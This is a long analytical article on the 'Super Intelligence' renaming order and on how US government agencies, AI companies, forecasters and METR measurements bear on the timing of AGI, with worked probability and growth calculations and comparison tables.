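Trump has treated the choice of words as a matter of loyalty. In October he wrote that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY", and he criticised the Wall Street Journal for not using his term. Officials may say "SI" to keep their jobs, or "AI" because they object to the order or forgot it, so we can't infer what they think about the technology from the term they use.

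### How the name obscures later statements

Critics objected to the name before Trump signed the order. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, and Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) pointed out that the term already had a technical meaning. An official who wanted to warn that superintelligence is near would naturally use the same term that agencies use for detention cameras.

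Some statements are already ambiguous. On 23 September Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence". The rest of his speech fits Trump's sense of the word, in which he was rejecting a global regulator for AI in general. In the technical sense, he was refusing international control of machines that might be more capable than all of humanity. Clayton wants the country to "stay the leaders in superintelligence", which a reader who knows the technical meaning could take as a disclosure that the United States already has a superintelligence.

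Since the renaming, listeners can infer less about an official's expectations from the word "superintelligence". Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 per cent of officials who expected superintelligence soon would previously have used the word in a speech about AI, compared with 5 per cent of other officials. A listener who thought there was a 10 per cent chance that a speaker expected it soon should have raised that estimate to (0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 47 per cent, on hearing the word. If 95 per cent of both groups now use it because the president told them to, the estimate should stay at 10 per cent.

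The White House argued in its fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) that "Super Intelligence" "conveys the true capabilities" of current systems, whereas "artificial intelligence" implies that they merely imitate or automate human thought. Guy Zidkia, chief executive of mylo AI, told Newsweek that the new term reflects the industry's move from specialised programs to more versatile ones and "acknowledges the direction" of change.

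Both arguments have some force against the word "artificial", but they don't justify replacing it with "Super". "Extreme Intelligence", which Trump also considered, would have sounded just as impressive without taking a term that researchers and legislators already used for something else. A better defence is that the order defines the term, so nobody who reads it needs to be misled. But the definition does little for people who hear the term in a speech and can't tell that it is capitalised, or for journalists who write it as one word.

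Replacing "Super Intelligence" with "AI" can help show which meaning a speaker intends. "The government will bring Super Intelligence to every school by 2028" becomes an ordinary promise about software. If a sentence no longer makes sense after the change, or if it compares the system with human abilities, the speaker may mean superintelligence in the technical sense. The check fails on sentences that make sense with either meaning, such as "Super Intelligence will transform the military within five years".

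If the SEC made the term mandatory, the confusion would spread to company filings. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic's IPO prospectus listed "existential risk to humanity" as a risk factor. Investors reading a warning about "Super Intelligence" in a prospectus would need to know whether it concerned a future system or the chatbot already on sale.

Officials can still write "artificial general intelligence", because the order replaces the terms "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" but does not mention AGI. The Pentagon's report under Section 1535 may therefore have to discuss how close "Super Intelligence" is to AGI. That would reverse the technical usage, in which superintelligence lies beyond AGI.

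## What intelligence and economic agencies have projected

The Pentagon's report to Congress in January 2027 may include an official estimate of when AGI will arrive. Other agencies already publish regular long-range projections. The National Intelligence Council, which looks about 20 years ahead, discussed AGI in 2021 without giving a date or a likelihood. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which projects the economy over 10 years and the federal debt over 30, projects that AI will speed up economic growth only slightly.

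### Global Trends 2040

The technology chapter of the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040*, published in 2021, describes AGI as a future system that "may match or exceed a human being's understanding and learning capacity". A chart of machine intelligence from 1970 to 2060 gives examples of narrow AI, such as aircraft autopilots, spam filters and self-driving cars. The chart's only entry for AGI is a note that its "emergence and capability are unclear".

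The council did give odds for other technologies. In the same chapter, it wrote that by 2040 governments "probably will conduct routine on-orbit servicing" of satellites, and that advances in biotechnology "most likely will" help societies reduce disease and hunger. Its use of "unclear" for AGI therefore suggests that its analysts had no shared view, or none they trusted enough to publish.

The council expected AI to transform almost all industries by 2040, creating some kinds of work and eliminating others. It also expected people to work alongside machines in many jobs and advised countries to retrain their workers. People would still do much of the work under this forecast, which is consistent with AGI either not existing in 2040 or being new, expensive or restricted.

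In 2016 the White House called human-level AI "very unlikely" within 20 years, so the "unclear" in *Global Trends* looks like a retreat from that forecast. But *Global Trends* is not an official forecast. According to a disclaimer reproduced in Value Match's repost, *CIA Global Trends A More Contested World 2040*, the report reflects the council's own perspective and is neither US policy nor the "official, coordinated view" of the intelligence community. The repost's title is misleading, because the council is part of ODNI, not the CIA.

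The National Intelligence Council wrote in *Welcome to Global Trends 2040* that its goal was "not to offer a specific prediction of the world in 2040". The Federation of American Scientists (2021) called the report "a new forecast", but then described its contents more accurately as a set of plausible futures. In one scenario, innovation in open societies leads to economic growth and a revival of democracy.

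### The intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment

The annual threat assessment has more authority than *Global Trends*. ODNI's *2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) reflects the views of all the intelligence agencies. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, told a House committee that her briefing on it did "not represent my personal views or opinions" (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, 2026). She had given the Senate intelligence committee a similar reminder in her opening statement a day earlier. An AGI date in such an assessment would be an official forecast, worded according to the agencies' probability scale.

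*US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (Defense One, 2026) describes AI as a major subtheme in 2026 and mentions its use in combat and its importance to economic competition. *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* (Kozlowskyj, 2026) emphasises the rivalry with China, which the agencies identified as the most prominent competitor in AI and quantum computing. Neither theme amounts to a timeline for AGI, because a country can be a dangerous rival in AI for decades without building it.

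A statement about a rival's pursuit of AGI is not a forecast of its arrival. If analysts wrote that China would "very likely" try to build AGI by 2030, they would mean that there was an 80 to 95 per cent chance that China would try. Someone who took the middle of that range and gave the attempt a 5 per cent chance of success would put the chance of a Chinese AGI by 2030 at about 4 per cent.

### The Council of Economic Advisers sets AGI aside

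The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, published in January 2026, describes AGI as a hypothetical AI that can perform all the intellectual tasks that people can, but notes that some definitions require only "many but not all" of them. It excludes AGI from its analysis. It uses "superintelligence" in roughly the researchers' sense because it came out eight months before Trump's renaming order.

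The economists noted that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Google all aim to build AGI or superintelligence. They called its implications an important subject for further study but "generally outside the scope" of a paper about narrow AI. They explained the omission by citing the economist Robin Hanson, who argued in 2001 that machines able to do every human task would cause explosive growth. The paper gives his growth rate as 45 per cent a year. Normally, a country that keeps adding machines gains less from each new one, because it runs short of people to work with them. Machines that could do those people's jobs too would remove that limit.

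The economists collected eight other estimates of how much AI might raise GDP, all of which assume that AI can only partly replace human labour. The lowest, by Daron Acemoglu, is 0.9 to 1.6 per cent after ten years, and the highest is 20 to 45 per cent. They summarised the whole range as 1 per cent "up to more than 45 percent", which is confusing because Hanson's figure is an annual growth rate, while the others are total effects on the size of the economy. A total gain of 45 per cent would make the economy 1.45 times as large as it would otherwise have been, whereas growth of 45 per cent a year would make it 41 times as large in a decade. They mention the difference in a note under their table, but a reader who sees only the summary could think that AGI would add little more than the most optimistic estimate for narrow AI.

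The paper gives no date for AGI. Citing the evaluator METR, the economists wrote that AI agents still could not fully replace even a remote executive assistant, but that the length of the tasks they could complete had doubled every seven months for six years. METR reported in November 2026 that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months. The economists also expected new technology to create jobs, as it usually has, but said AI might be an exception if it could "work as independently as humans do", without estimating how likely that was.

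AI News (2026) presented the paper as a White House prediction of AI growth. The economists predicted that generative AI would bring a "new wave of profound economic transformation", but the growth estimates in their table are all other people's. AI News also wrote that AI investment had raised GDP by 1.3 per cent in the first half of 2025, whereas the paper gives 1.3 per cent as an annualised rate, which adds about 0.65 per cent over six months.

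### The budget office's baseline

CBO, which works for Congress, publishes a baseline projection of the economy and the budget that assumes current laws stay generally the same. In *The Budget and Economic Outlook*, its director, Swagel (2026), told senators in March that real (inflation-adjusted) GDP would grow by 2.2 per cent in 2026 and then by 1.8 per cent a year until 2036. He gave the wider use of generative AI as one reason for faster productivity growth but did not mention AGI.

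*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) reports that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) assumes AI will add only 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over the coming decade. Total factor productivity is the output that businesses get from a given amount of labour and capital. CBO has not published a figure for later years. Kitco's *US budget deficit to grow to $1.853 trillion in FY2026, CBO says* (2026) describes the 0.1 points as extra economic output, which is slightly inaccurate because the assumption covers only businesses outside farming, about three-quarters of the economy.

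CBO wrote about AI before it made numerical estimates about it. Its first report on AI, which the House Budget Committee (2024) commissioned, came out in December 2024 and was qualitative.

The administration expects much faster growth than CBO does. The White House's *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2026) forecasts 3.0 per cent a year over the 11-year budget window, which AEI contrasts with CBO's 1.8 per cent. The gap matters for interest rates as well as debt, because the administration cited an expected AI productivity boost to argue for lower rates, and Kevin Warsh, its nominee to lead the Federal Reserve, accepted the argument. Both forecasts are far from Hanson's.

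| Annual growth | Size of the economy after ten years, if it starts at 1 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8% (CBO's baseline) | 1.20 | 39 years |
| 3.0% (White House forecast) | 1.34 | 23 years |
| 45% (Hanson, if machines do every task) | 41 | Under 2 years |

### How a scenario differs from the baseline

CBO's figures for productivity and debt show how economists get from a baseline to a scenario.

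1. CBO starts with history. It bases its long-run forecast of total factor productivity on a weighted average of growth over 25 years, as Betz (2025), in *CBO's Economic Forecast*, explains.
2. It then adjusts for policies or changes that differ greatly from those of the past 25 years. The adjustment for AI is the 0.1 points a year.
3. It combines productivity with projections of the labour force, investment, taxes and spending. Productivity grows by an average of 1.1 per cent a year over three decades, and federal debt rises from 101 per cent of GDP in 2026 to 175 per cent in 2056. This is the baseline, which CBO (2026) aims at the middle of the range of likely outcomes under current law.
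4. To build a scenario, someone changes an assumption. Dynan and her co-authors raise productivity growth by 0.5 points a year, to 1.6 per cent.
5. They work out the consequences, mostly with CBO's own estimates of how the budget responds to growth. GDP is about 5 per cent higher than in the baseline after one decade, 10 per cent after two and 16 per cent after three. Debt in 2056 is 39 points lower, at about 136 per cent of GDP.

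The scenario shows what would happen to the debt if productivity grew that fast, but gives no reason to expect such growth. Dynan and colleagues attach no probabilities to their four scenarios, a task they consider "exceedingly difficult". Their most drastic scenario adds a full percentage point to annual productivity growth and removes 6 per cent of workers from employment, with all the extra income going to wealthy owners of capital. That would be a severe upheaval, but most people would still have work, so it falls far short of a scenario in which machines can do every job.

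CBO also publishes scenarios that differ from its own forecast and are not themselves forecasts. *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* (2026) includes four that would each add between $166 billion and $379 billion to the ten-year deficit of $24.4 trillion that CBO projects.

A columnist made roughly this mistake in The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025), writing that Trump's economic team believed in "the CBO's optimistic vision" of AI and debt. The team may well have believed in it, but it was a scenario rather than a forecast. CBO's next baseline projected that debt would rise to a record share of GDP.

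Faster growth might not reduce the debt as much as the scenario implies. Douglas Elmendorf, a former CBO director and one of Dynan's co-authors, told Columbia Gorge News that the improvement depends on the government doing nothing about the disruption AI causes, and that he neither expects nor recommends such inaction. Fox, a Bloomberg columnist, thinks AGI would certainly raise productivity but might also have unwelcome side effects. He points out that the fastest productivity growth in US history began with the Great Depression, which doubled the ratio of debt to GDP in under five years.

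### Whether slow growth means no AGI

CBO's projections for workers describe an economy in which machines have not taken over most jobs. CBO projects that unemployment will fall to 4.2 per cent in 2032, employers will add an average of 44,000 jobs a month between 2028 and 2036, and wages and salaries will stay at about 42 per cent of GDP throughout the projection period. It also projects that productivity per worker will grow more slowly after 2030 than before, although many AI companies would expect AGI to be spreading through the economy in the early 2030s. If AGI arrived by 2030 and businesses adopted it quickly, at least some of these figures would be badly wrong.

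CBO's baseline does not show that the agency thinks AGI is unlikely by 2036. The method uses an average of the past 25 years, none of which had AGI, so it leaves AGI out unless someone decides to add it. The baseline would look the same whether CBO had considered the possibility and rejected it or had never tried to estimate it.

Another complication is that new technology can take years to raise productivity. The Council of Economic Advisers noted that much of the productivity growth of the 1990s came from technology that businesses had invested in during the 1970s and 1980s. AGI might spread faster than computers did, because software is easy to copy and a capable system could help install itself. Even so, if AGI arrived in 2035, it might barely affect GDP by the end of CBO's projection.

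CBO's stated uncertainty also leaves some room for AGI. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) gives about a two-thirds chance that GDP, without adjusting for inflation, will grow by an average of 2.7 to 5.1 per cent a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. One year at Hanson's rate, with ordinary growth in the other eleven, would lift the average to about 7 per cent, well above that range. If the remaining one-third chance is split evenly above and below the range, the chance of faster growth from all causes, which could include AGI, is about one in six.

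The same range allows an estimate of how much including AGI would have changed CBO's baseline. A middle projection is equally likely to be too high or too low. Adding a chance of explosive growth raises it, but only slightly if the chance is small. The following figures assume that CBO's range comes from a bell-shaped curve and that growth with AGI would exceed almost anything on that curve.

| Chance of AGI causing explosive growth by 2036 | Increase in the middle projection of annual growth |
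|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 points |
| 5% | 0.08 points |
| 10% | 0.17 points |
| 30% | 0.70 points |

CBO's entire allowance for AI adds about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth. Someone who followed its rule strictly and gave explosive growth a 30 per cent chance would have added seven times as much. An allowance of 0.1 points implies a chance of about 6 per cent at most, and only if the ordinary effects of chatbots and coding tools add nothing.

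So either CBO thinks AGI is very unlikely to transform the economy by 2036, or it has not included AGI in its calculations. The second explanation fits its method better, since Swagel and the published account of the baseline both describe only the adoption of generative AI. Elmendorf would "put in a bigger boost" if he were writing the forecast now, though he doesn't think anybody can know the right figure. This is his personal forecast about productivity, and he gave no date for AGI.

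There is a respectable case for the convention. In *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, a 2025 article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Wynne and Derr note that US output per person has grown by about 1.9 per cent a year since 1870, through two world wars, the Depression and the arrival of electricity, engines and computers. People thought those technologies at least as important in their day as AI seems now, yet forecasters who had raised their long-run estimates for each one would usually have been too high. This record is a good guide to the effects of AI as another useful technology, but a poor guide to those of AGI, because none of the earlier inventions could do every task that people do, and Hanson's result depends on that ability.

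Congress uses CBO's baseline to judge the cost of legislation, whether or not it matches what CBO's staff privately expect. Congress is therefore basing budget decisions on a projection in which AGI has had no noticeable effect by 2036, while asking the Pentagon to plan for systems that "approach or achieve" AGI.

### Federal Reserve scenarios

Federal Reserve officials have often spoken about AI. Barr (2025), a member of the Fed's Board of Governors, told an audience in Singapore that governors had given at least seven speeches with "AI" in the title in the past year. A governor had discussed the use of AI in consumer lending as early as 1997.

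Barr has usually presented scenarios. He gave a speech in New York in February 2025 titled *Artificial Intelligence: Hypothetical Scenarios for the Future* and one in Iceland that May titled *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market: A Scenario-Based Approach*. On 17 February 2026 he described three possible futures. Axios' *Fed governor Barr* (2026) reported that they ranged from widespread adoption that wrecks the job market to a complete stall in the technology's uptake. Gioino (2026) highlighted the scenario with a large population of "unemployable" workers in *Fed governor lays out 3 AI scenarios*.

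The speech gave a range of possible outcomes, including AI stalling and AI taking over much of the labour market, which cannot both happen. Axios described it as an outline of how a top Fed official "anticipates" that AI could shape the economy, which is too strong if it suggests that he expected any one outcome. The range is still useful to a central bank, because mass unemployment and a failed investment boom would call for different responses.

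### The Dallas Fed's singularity chart

One chart made Wynne and Derr's article far better known than most regional economic research. The chart shows several possible paths for US output per person from 2024 to 2050, including two in which a technological singularity occurs, meaning that AI surpasses human intelligence and causes rapid, unpredictable change. In the benign scenario, machines learn to produce everything and scarcity ends, so output per person rises steeply. In the other, malevolent machines cause human extinction and output falls to zero.

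Wynne and Derr called both lines hypothetical and wrote that there was "little empirical evidence" for putting much weight on either. They thought it more reasonable to suppose that AI would add 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for ten years. That would raise growth from its trend of 1.9 per cent to 2.2 per cent for a decade and make people about 3 per cent richer in 2050 than they would otherwise be. They described the difference, a few thousand dollars a person, as "not trivial but not earth shattering either".

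AIgazine wrote that the Fed was "openly modeling both exponential growth and catastrophic decline", but Richey, in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, complained that no model, regression or spreadsheet lay behind the two lines. Richey is right that the lines illustrate an idea and do not come from a calculation. But the researchers drew these possibilities in order to dismiss them, so Richey's title hardly fits. Thornhill, in *Who's right about AI*, reported the researchers' doubts about a large effect more faithfully, although he called growth of 2.1 per cent their "central forecast", when their text describes a scenario and implies 2.2 per cent.

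The chart is not a prediction of a singularity, and the article names no year for one. The phrase "near future" appears only in the extinction scenario, which Wynne and Derr go on to discount. The article ends with a disclaimer that its views are the authors' own and should not be attributed to the Dallas Fed or the Federal Reserve System.

A better criticism of the article is that Wynne and Derr did not explain why they based their preferred line on the lowest figure in a Goldman Sachs range, though they disclosed that they had. As Moneywise points out, the range runs from 0.3 to 3.0 points, with a median of 1.5. At the median, people would be about 16 per cent richer after ten years than on the old trend, and at the top about 34 per cent richer. Either gain would be much larger than the one they drew, and neither would require AGI.

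## How other institutions' timelines compare

CBO's projections to 2036 do not include AGI, but the heads of the leading AI companies expect it well before then, mostly between late 2026 and 2029. Researchers have given later dates in surveys, and most governments have not published a date.

### What the companies expect

In October 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said AGI could arrive in two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). That would be between late 2028 and late 2029. His definition is strict because it requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) describes a test he has proposed, in which a system is trained only on what people knew by 1911 to see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

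*Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) compares two of Hassabis's forecasts. In January 2026 he thought AGI was five to ten years away, and a few months later he said "maybe like 2030 plus or minus a year". The middle of his range therefore moved from mid-2033 to 2030. The progress of AI agents seems to have made him more confident, although in April he still listed continual learning, memory and reliable reasoning among the unsolved problems.

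Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, forecasts a less demanding milestone that he calls "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with a 50 per cent chance of reaching it by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. On 25 November he provisionally estimated a 65 per cent chance before 2028.

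Anthropic has given the earliest dates. In March 2025, in response to a request for comments on the AI Action Plan, it told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work on their own for days or weeks. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had said in January 2025 that AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" was two to three years away, or January 2028 at the latest.

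*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its newest statement, told prospective investors in November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress in AI research. The threshold requires AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the work, with automated research as a plausible cause.

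In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, OpenAI said it was making strong progress towards its target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), such a system could set its own research questions, but OpenAI wants it to work under human supervision. The date is not a forecast of AGI, because a system could meet this target and still be unable to do many other jobs.

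### Forecasters and surveys

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, shortened its timelines in November 2026. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote that the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would apparently happen in 2027 "after all". Zvi disagrees in *Quickly, There's No Time*, putting the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at under 50 per cent, though not far under. He thinks some people are treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility.

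These are among the shortest timelines anyone forecasts. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the forecasters as part of a small world, and notes that even in that world most people expect the extreme dangers in a few years rather than a few months. Marcus remains at the other end of the range, and wrote in mid-2026 that AGI would not arrive this decade.

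Large surveys of researchers take longer to appear, so they lag behind events. In late 2023, a survey of 2,778 researchers produced a median forecast of 2047 for unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. That forecast is now out of date as a guide to expert opinion. In the newer survey, from March 2025, nearly 500 researchers gave their views on whether scaling up current methods would produce AGI, but not on when AGI would arrive. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, had a median of 2031 in December 2024. Its definition of AGI includes a physical task, assembling a model car, which most of the companies' definitions do not require.

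### Governments and international bodies

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by about 30 countries, gives no date for AGI. It says progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its current pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research.

Britain has published scenarios and measurements. In 2023 the Government Office for Science described five versions of the world in 2030. In one, a big lab launches a service that it calls AGI, and in another AI disappoints. It did not say which was more likely. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, estimated in December 2025 that the length of the hacking tasks they could complete was doubling about every eight months. This rate describes progress in one skill and cannot be used to work out a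 date for AGI.

Chinese official texts set target dates for adopting AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The government could meet both goals with the AI available in 2025.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, is the main exception. In May 2025 she said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, officials had thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, and that "now we expect this to happen already next year". Her date was largely AI companies' forecast, although "we" makes it sound like the Commission's. When campaigners asked for the evidence, the Commission pointed partly to public statements by the companies' executives. A group of scientists called on her to retract the remark.

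### The timelines side by side

The statements below are the latest of their kind from each institution, apart from those marked as history. US government statements are at the bottom.

| Institution or person | Event | Date or probability | Date of statement | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | AGI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years (late 2028 to late 2029) | October 2026 | Executive's forecast |
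| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | Minimal AGI: the cognitive tasks most people typically do | 65% before 2028 | November 2026 | Executive's forecast |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher under human supervision | March 2028 | September 2026 | Company target |
| Anthropic | Powerful AI: Nobel-level ability in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 | March 2025 | Company forecast |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | Two to three years (by January 2028) | January 2025 | Executive's forecast |
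| Anthropic | AI progress twice as fast because of AI | "May imminently" happen | November 2026 | Disclosure to investors |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Intelligence explosion | 2027 | November 2026 | Research group director's forecast |
| Gary Marcus | AGI, on Hassabis's definition | Not this decade | Mid-2026 | Critic's forecast |
| Metaculus users | AGI, including a physical task | 50% by 2031 | December 2024 | Pooled forecast (history) |
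| 2,778 AI researchers | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 | Late 2023 | Survey median (history) |
| International AI Safety Report | None | None | February 2026 | Expert assessment |
| UK Government Office for Science | Five versions of 2030 | None | 2023 | Scenario (history) |
| UK AI Security Institute | None | None | December 2025 | Measurement |
| Ursula von der Leyen, European Commission | AI approaches human reasoning | 2026 | May 2025 | Leader's remark |
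| China's State Council | Adoption of AI devices and agents | Over 70% by 2027, over 90% by 2030 | August 2025 | Policy target |
| White House | Broadly applicable intelligence at or above human level | "Very unlikely" by October 2036 | October 2016 | Official forecast |
| Ben Buchanan, former White House adviser | Something close to AGI | Quite likely by January 2029 | March 2025 | Personal forecast |
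| Sriram Krishnan, White House adviser | "Imminent" AGI, undefined | "Effectively proven wrong" | August 2025 | Personal forecast |
| US Congress, Section 1535 | AI that approaches or achieves AGI, undefined | None | December 2025 | Contingency planning |

### How a definition moves the date

Legg's forecast shows how much timelines can differ just because of how AGI is defined. Besides minimal AGI, he defines "full AGI", which covers everything human minds can do, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Hassabis's definition is much closer to full AGI.

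Suppose a forecaster gives minimal AGI Legg's 65 per cent chance and places all of it in 2027. With invented numbers for the rest, the forecaster gives minimal AGI a 15 per cent chance of arriving in 2028, 10 per cent in 2029 and 10 per cent after 2030, and thinks a gap of three, four, five or six years between minimal and full AGI equally likely. Full AGI can then arrive by the end of 2030 only if minimal AGI comes in 2027 and the gap is three years, which has a chance of 0.65 × 0.25, or about 16 per cent. The same calculation gives 36 per cent by the end of 2031 and 59 per cent by the end of 2032.

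| | Minimal AGI | Full AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Median year | 2027 | 2032 |
| Chance by the end of 2030 | 90% | 16% |
| The same chance on the US intelligence scale | Very likely | Very unlikely |

Asked whether "AGI" will exist by the end of 2030, the same forecaster could honestly answer "very likely" or "very unlikely" depending on the definition, without changing any belief about the technology. By the loosest definitions, AGI already exists. Executives at Nvidia and OpenAI have claimed that it has been achieved, which Legg calls premature.

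Different definitions do not explain every disagreement. Marcus wrote that he shares Hassabis's definition, yet he rejects Hassabis's date because the two disagree about how hard the remaining problems are.

### Targets, medians and interests

Whoever sets a target partly controls whether it is met. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met an earlier goal, an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI both defined the goal and judged whether it had been met, whereas a forecaster betting on the outcome would have wanted an independent judge. The company could also miss its March 2028 target for an automated researcher because it chose to slow down for safety, which would be little evidence about whether such a system was technically possible.

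Medians are also hard to compare with single dates. The 2047 date in the researchers' survey represents even odds for the typical respondent. Hassabis gave no probability for his estimate of two to three years, so he might be 55 or 95 per cent confident in it. Legg gave a 65 per cent chance of minimal AGI by the end of 2027, which leaves a 35 per cent chance that it arrives later, possibly much later.

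Most of the people in the table also benefit from being believed. Hassabis has acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously. Anthropic gave its dates to the White House while asking for policies such as stronger export controls and more electricity for data centres. Its November statement to investors is different, because a company selling shares can be sued for misleading them, but the legal risk did not make its wording more precise. The statement says "may imminently meet", and Sherman Kent reserved "may" for events with no stated odds.

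Interests can also lead people to forecast later dates. White House advisers who oppose new regulation benefit from the view that AGI is far off, and a long-standing critic has a reputation to defend. Both kinds of forecast need checking against public evidence.

### What METR's measurements show

The best-known evidence comes from METR, the nonprofit evaluator whose figures the Council of Economic Advisers cited. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50 per cent time horizon. The researchers timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then had AI models attempt the same tasks. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on about half the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the model itself needs.

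The time horizon of the best public models was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

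A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 74 times as long as 27 hours, so this trend would reach it after log₂(74), or about 6.2, doublings. The date depends on the doubling time, for which METR has published several estimates.

| Doubling time | Source of the estimate | Horizon reaches a working month (167 hours) | Horizon reaches a working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | METR, November 2026 | September 2027 | Autumn 2028 |
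| 4.3 months | METR, January 2026, for models since 2023 | Autumn 2027 | Early 2029 |
| 7 months | METR, March 2025, for models since 2019 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

None of these is a date for AGI. A model that completed half of all year-long software projects would be extraordinary, but it would fail at the other half and might be much worse at other kinds of work. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* made this point in 2025, when many people took METR's first chart as confirmation that AGI was five years away.

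The measurements are rough for the longest tasks. In a January 2026 update, METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, then one of the strongest models, at 320 minutes, with a plausible range from 170 to 729. It had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. The trend is real, but its slope depends on which tasks the testers choose. When METR changed its set of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though the two sets largely overlapped.

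It is unclear how far success on checkable tasks carries over to other work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically, which makes it easier to train models by trial and reward. METR's November tests also included tasks that need judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to research next is closer to these tasks than to fixing a program, so this weakness matters for any forecast that relies on AI automating AI research.

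### From tests to real research

Companies have begun to publish data on their own work. *Research acceleration* (2026), a second OpenAI report from November, estimates how often agents finished real research tasks without help.

| Human time the task would take | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The 50 per cent point is therefore a little over two hours, less than a tenth of METR's 27 hours. Results varied with the kind of task, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam concludes from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the famous charts badly overstate what AI can do and how fast it is improving.

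The figures support the first half of this conclusion better than the second. In October, the agents' success rate fell by about 11 percentage points each time the length of a task doubled. If that pattern held for longer tasks, the agents would have completed tasks of 8 to 16 hours about 24 per cent of the time, roughly their success rate on tasks of 2 to 4 hours in March. Task length at that success rate would then have doubled twice in seven months, or once every 3.5 months, almost exactly METR's rate. The estimate is crude, and Naam found much slower growth between June and October when he required 80 per cent success. But if the two rates are similar, agents' performance on real work at OpenAI trails their performance on METR's tests by about a year, and the delay is not growing.

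Four METR researchers also spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded in November that AI development there was running very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of AI. Cotra, who works at METR but not on that project, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation is naive because faster research can produce still faster research only if AI also takes over the slowest steps. OpenAI notes that the least automatable tasks and the supply of computing power become the bottlenecks as the rest speeds up.

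Outsiders can't properly check the Anthropic finding because the company redacted the most important data as proprietary. Cotra herself has called for much more and better evidence. In 2016, the White House's advisers had workshops and a survey. Forecasters in late 2026 know far more, but the companies still hold the most informative data.

### Why a date for AGI may be a poor guide to its effects

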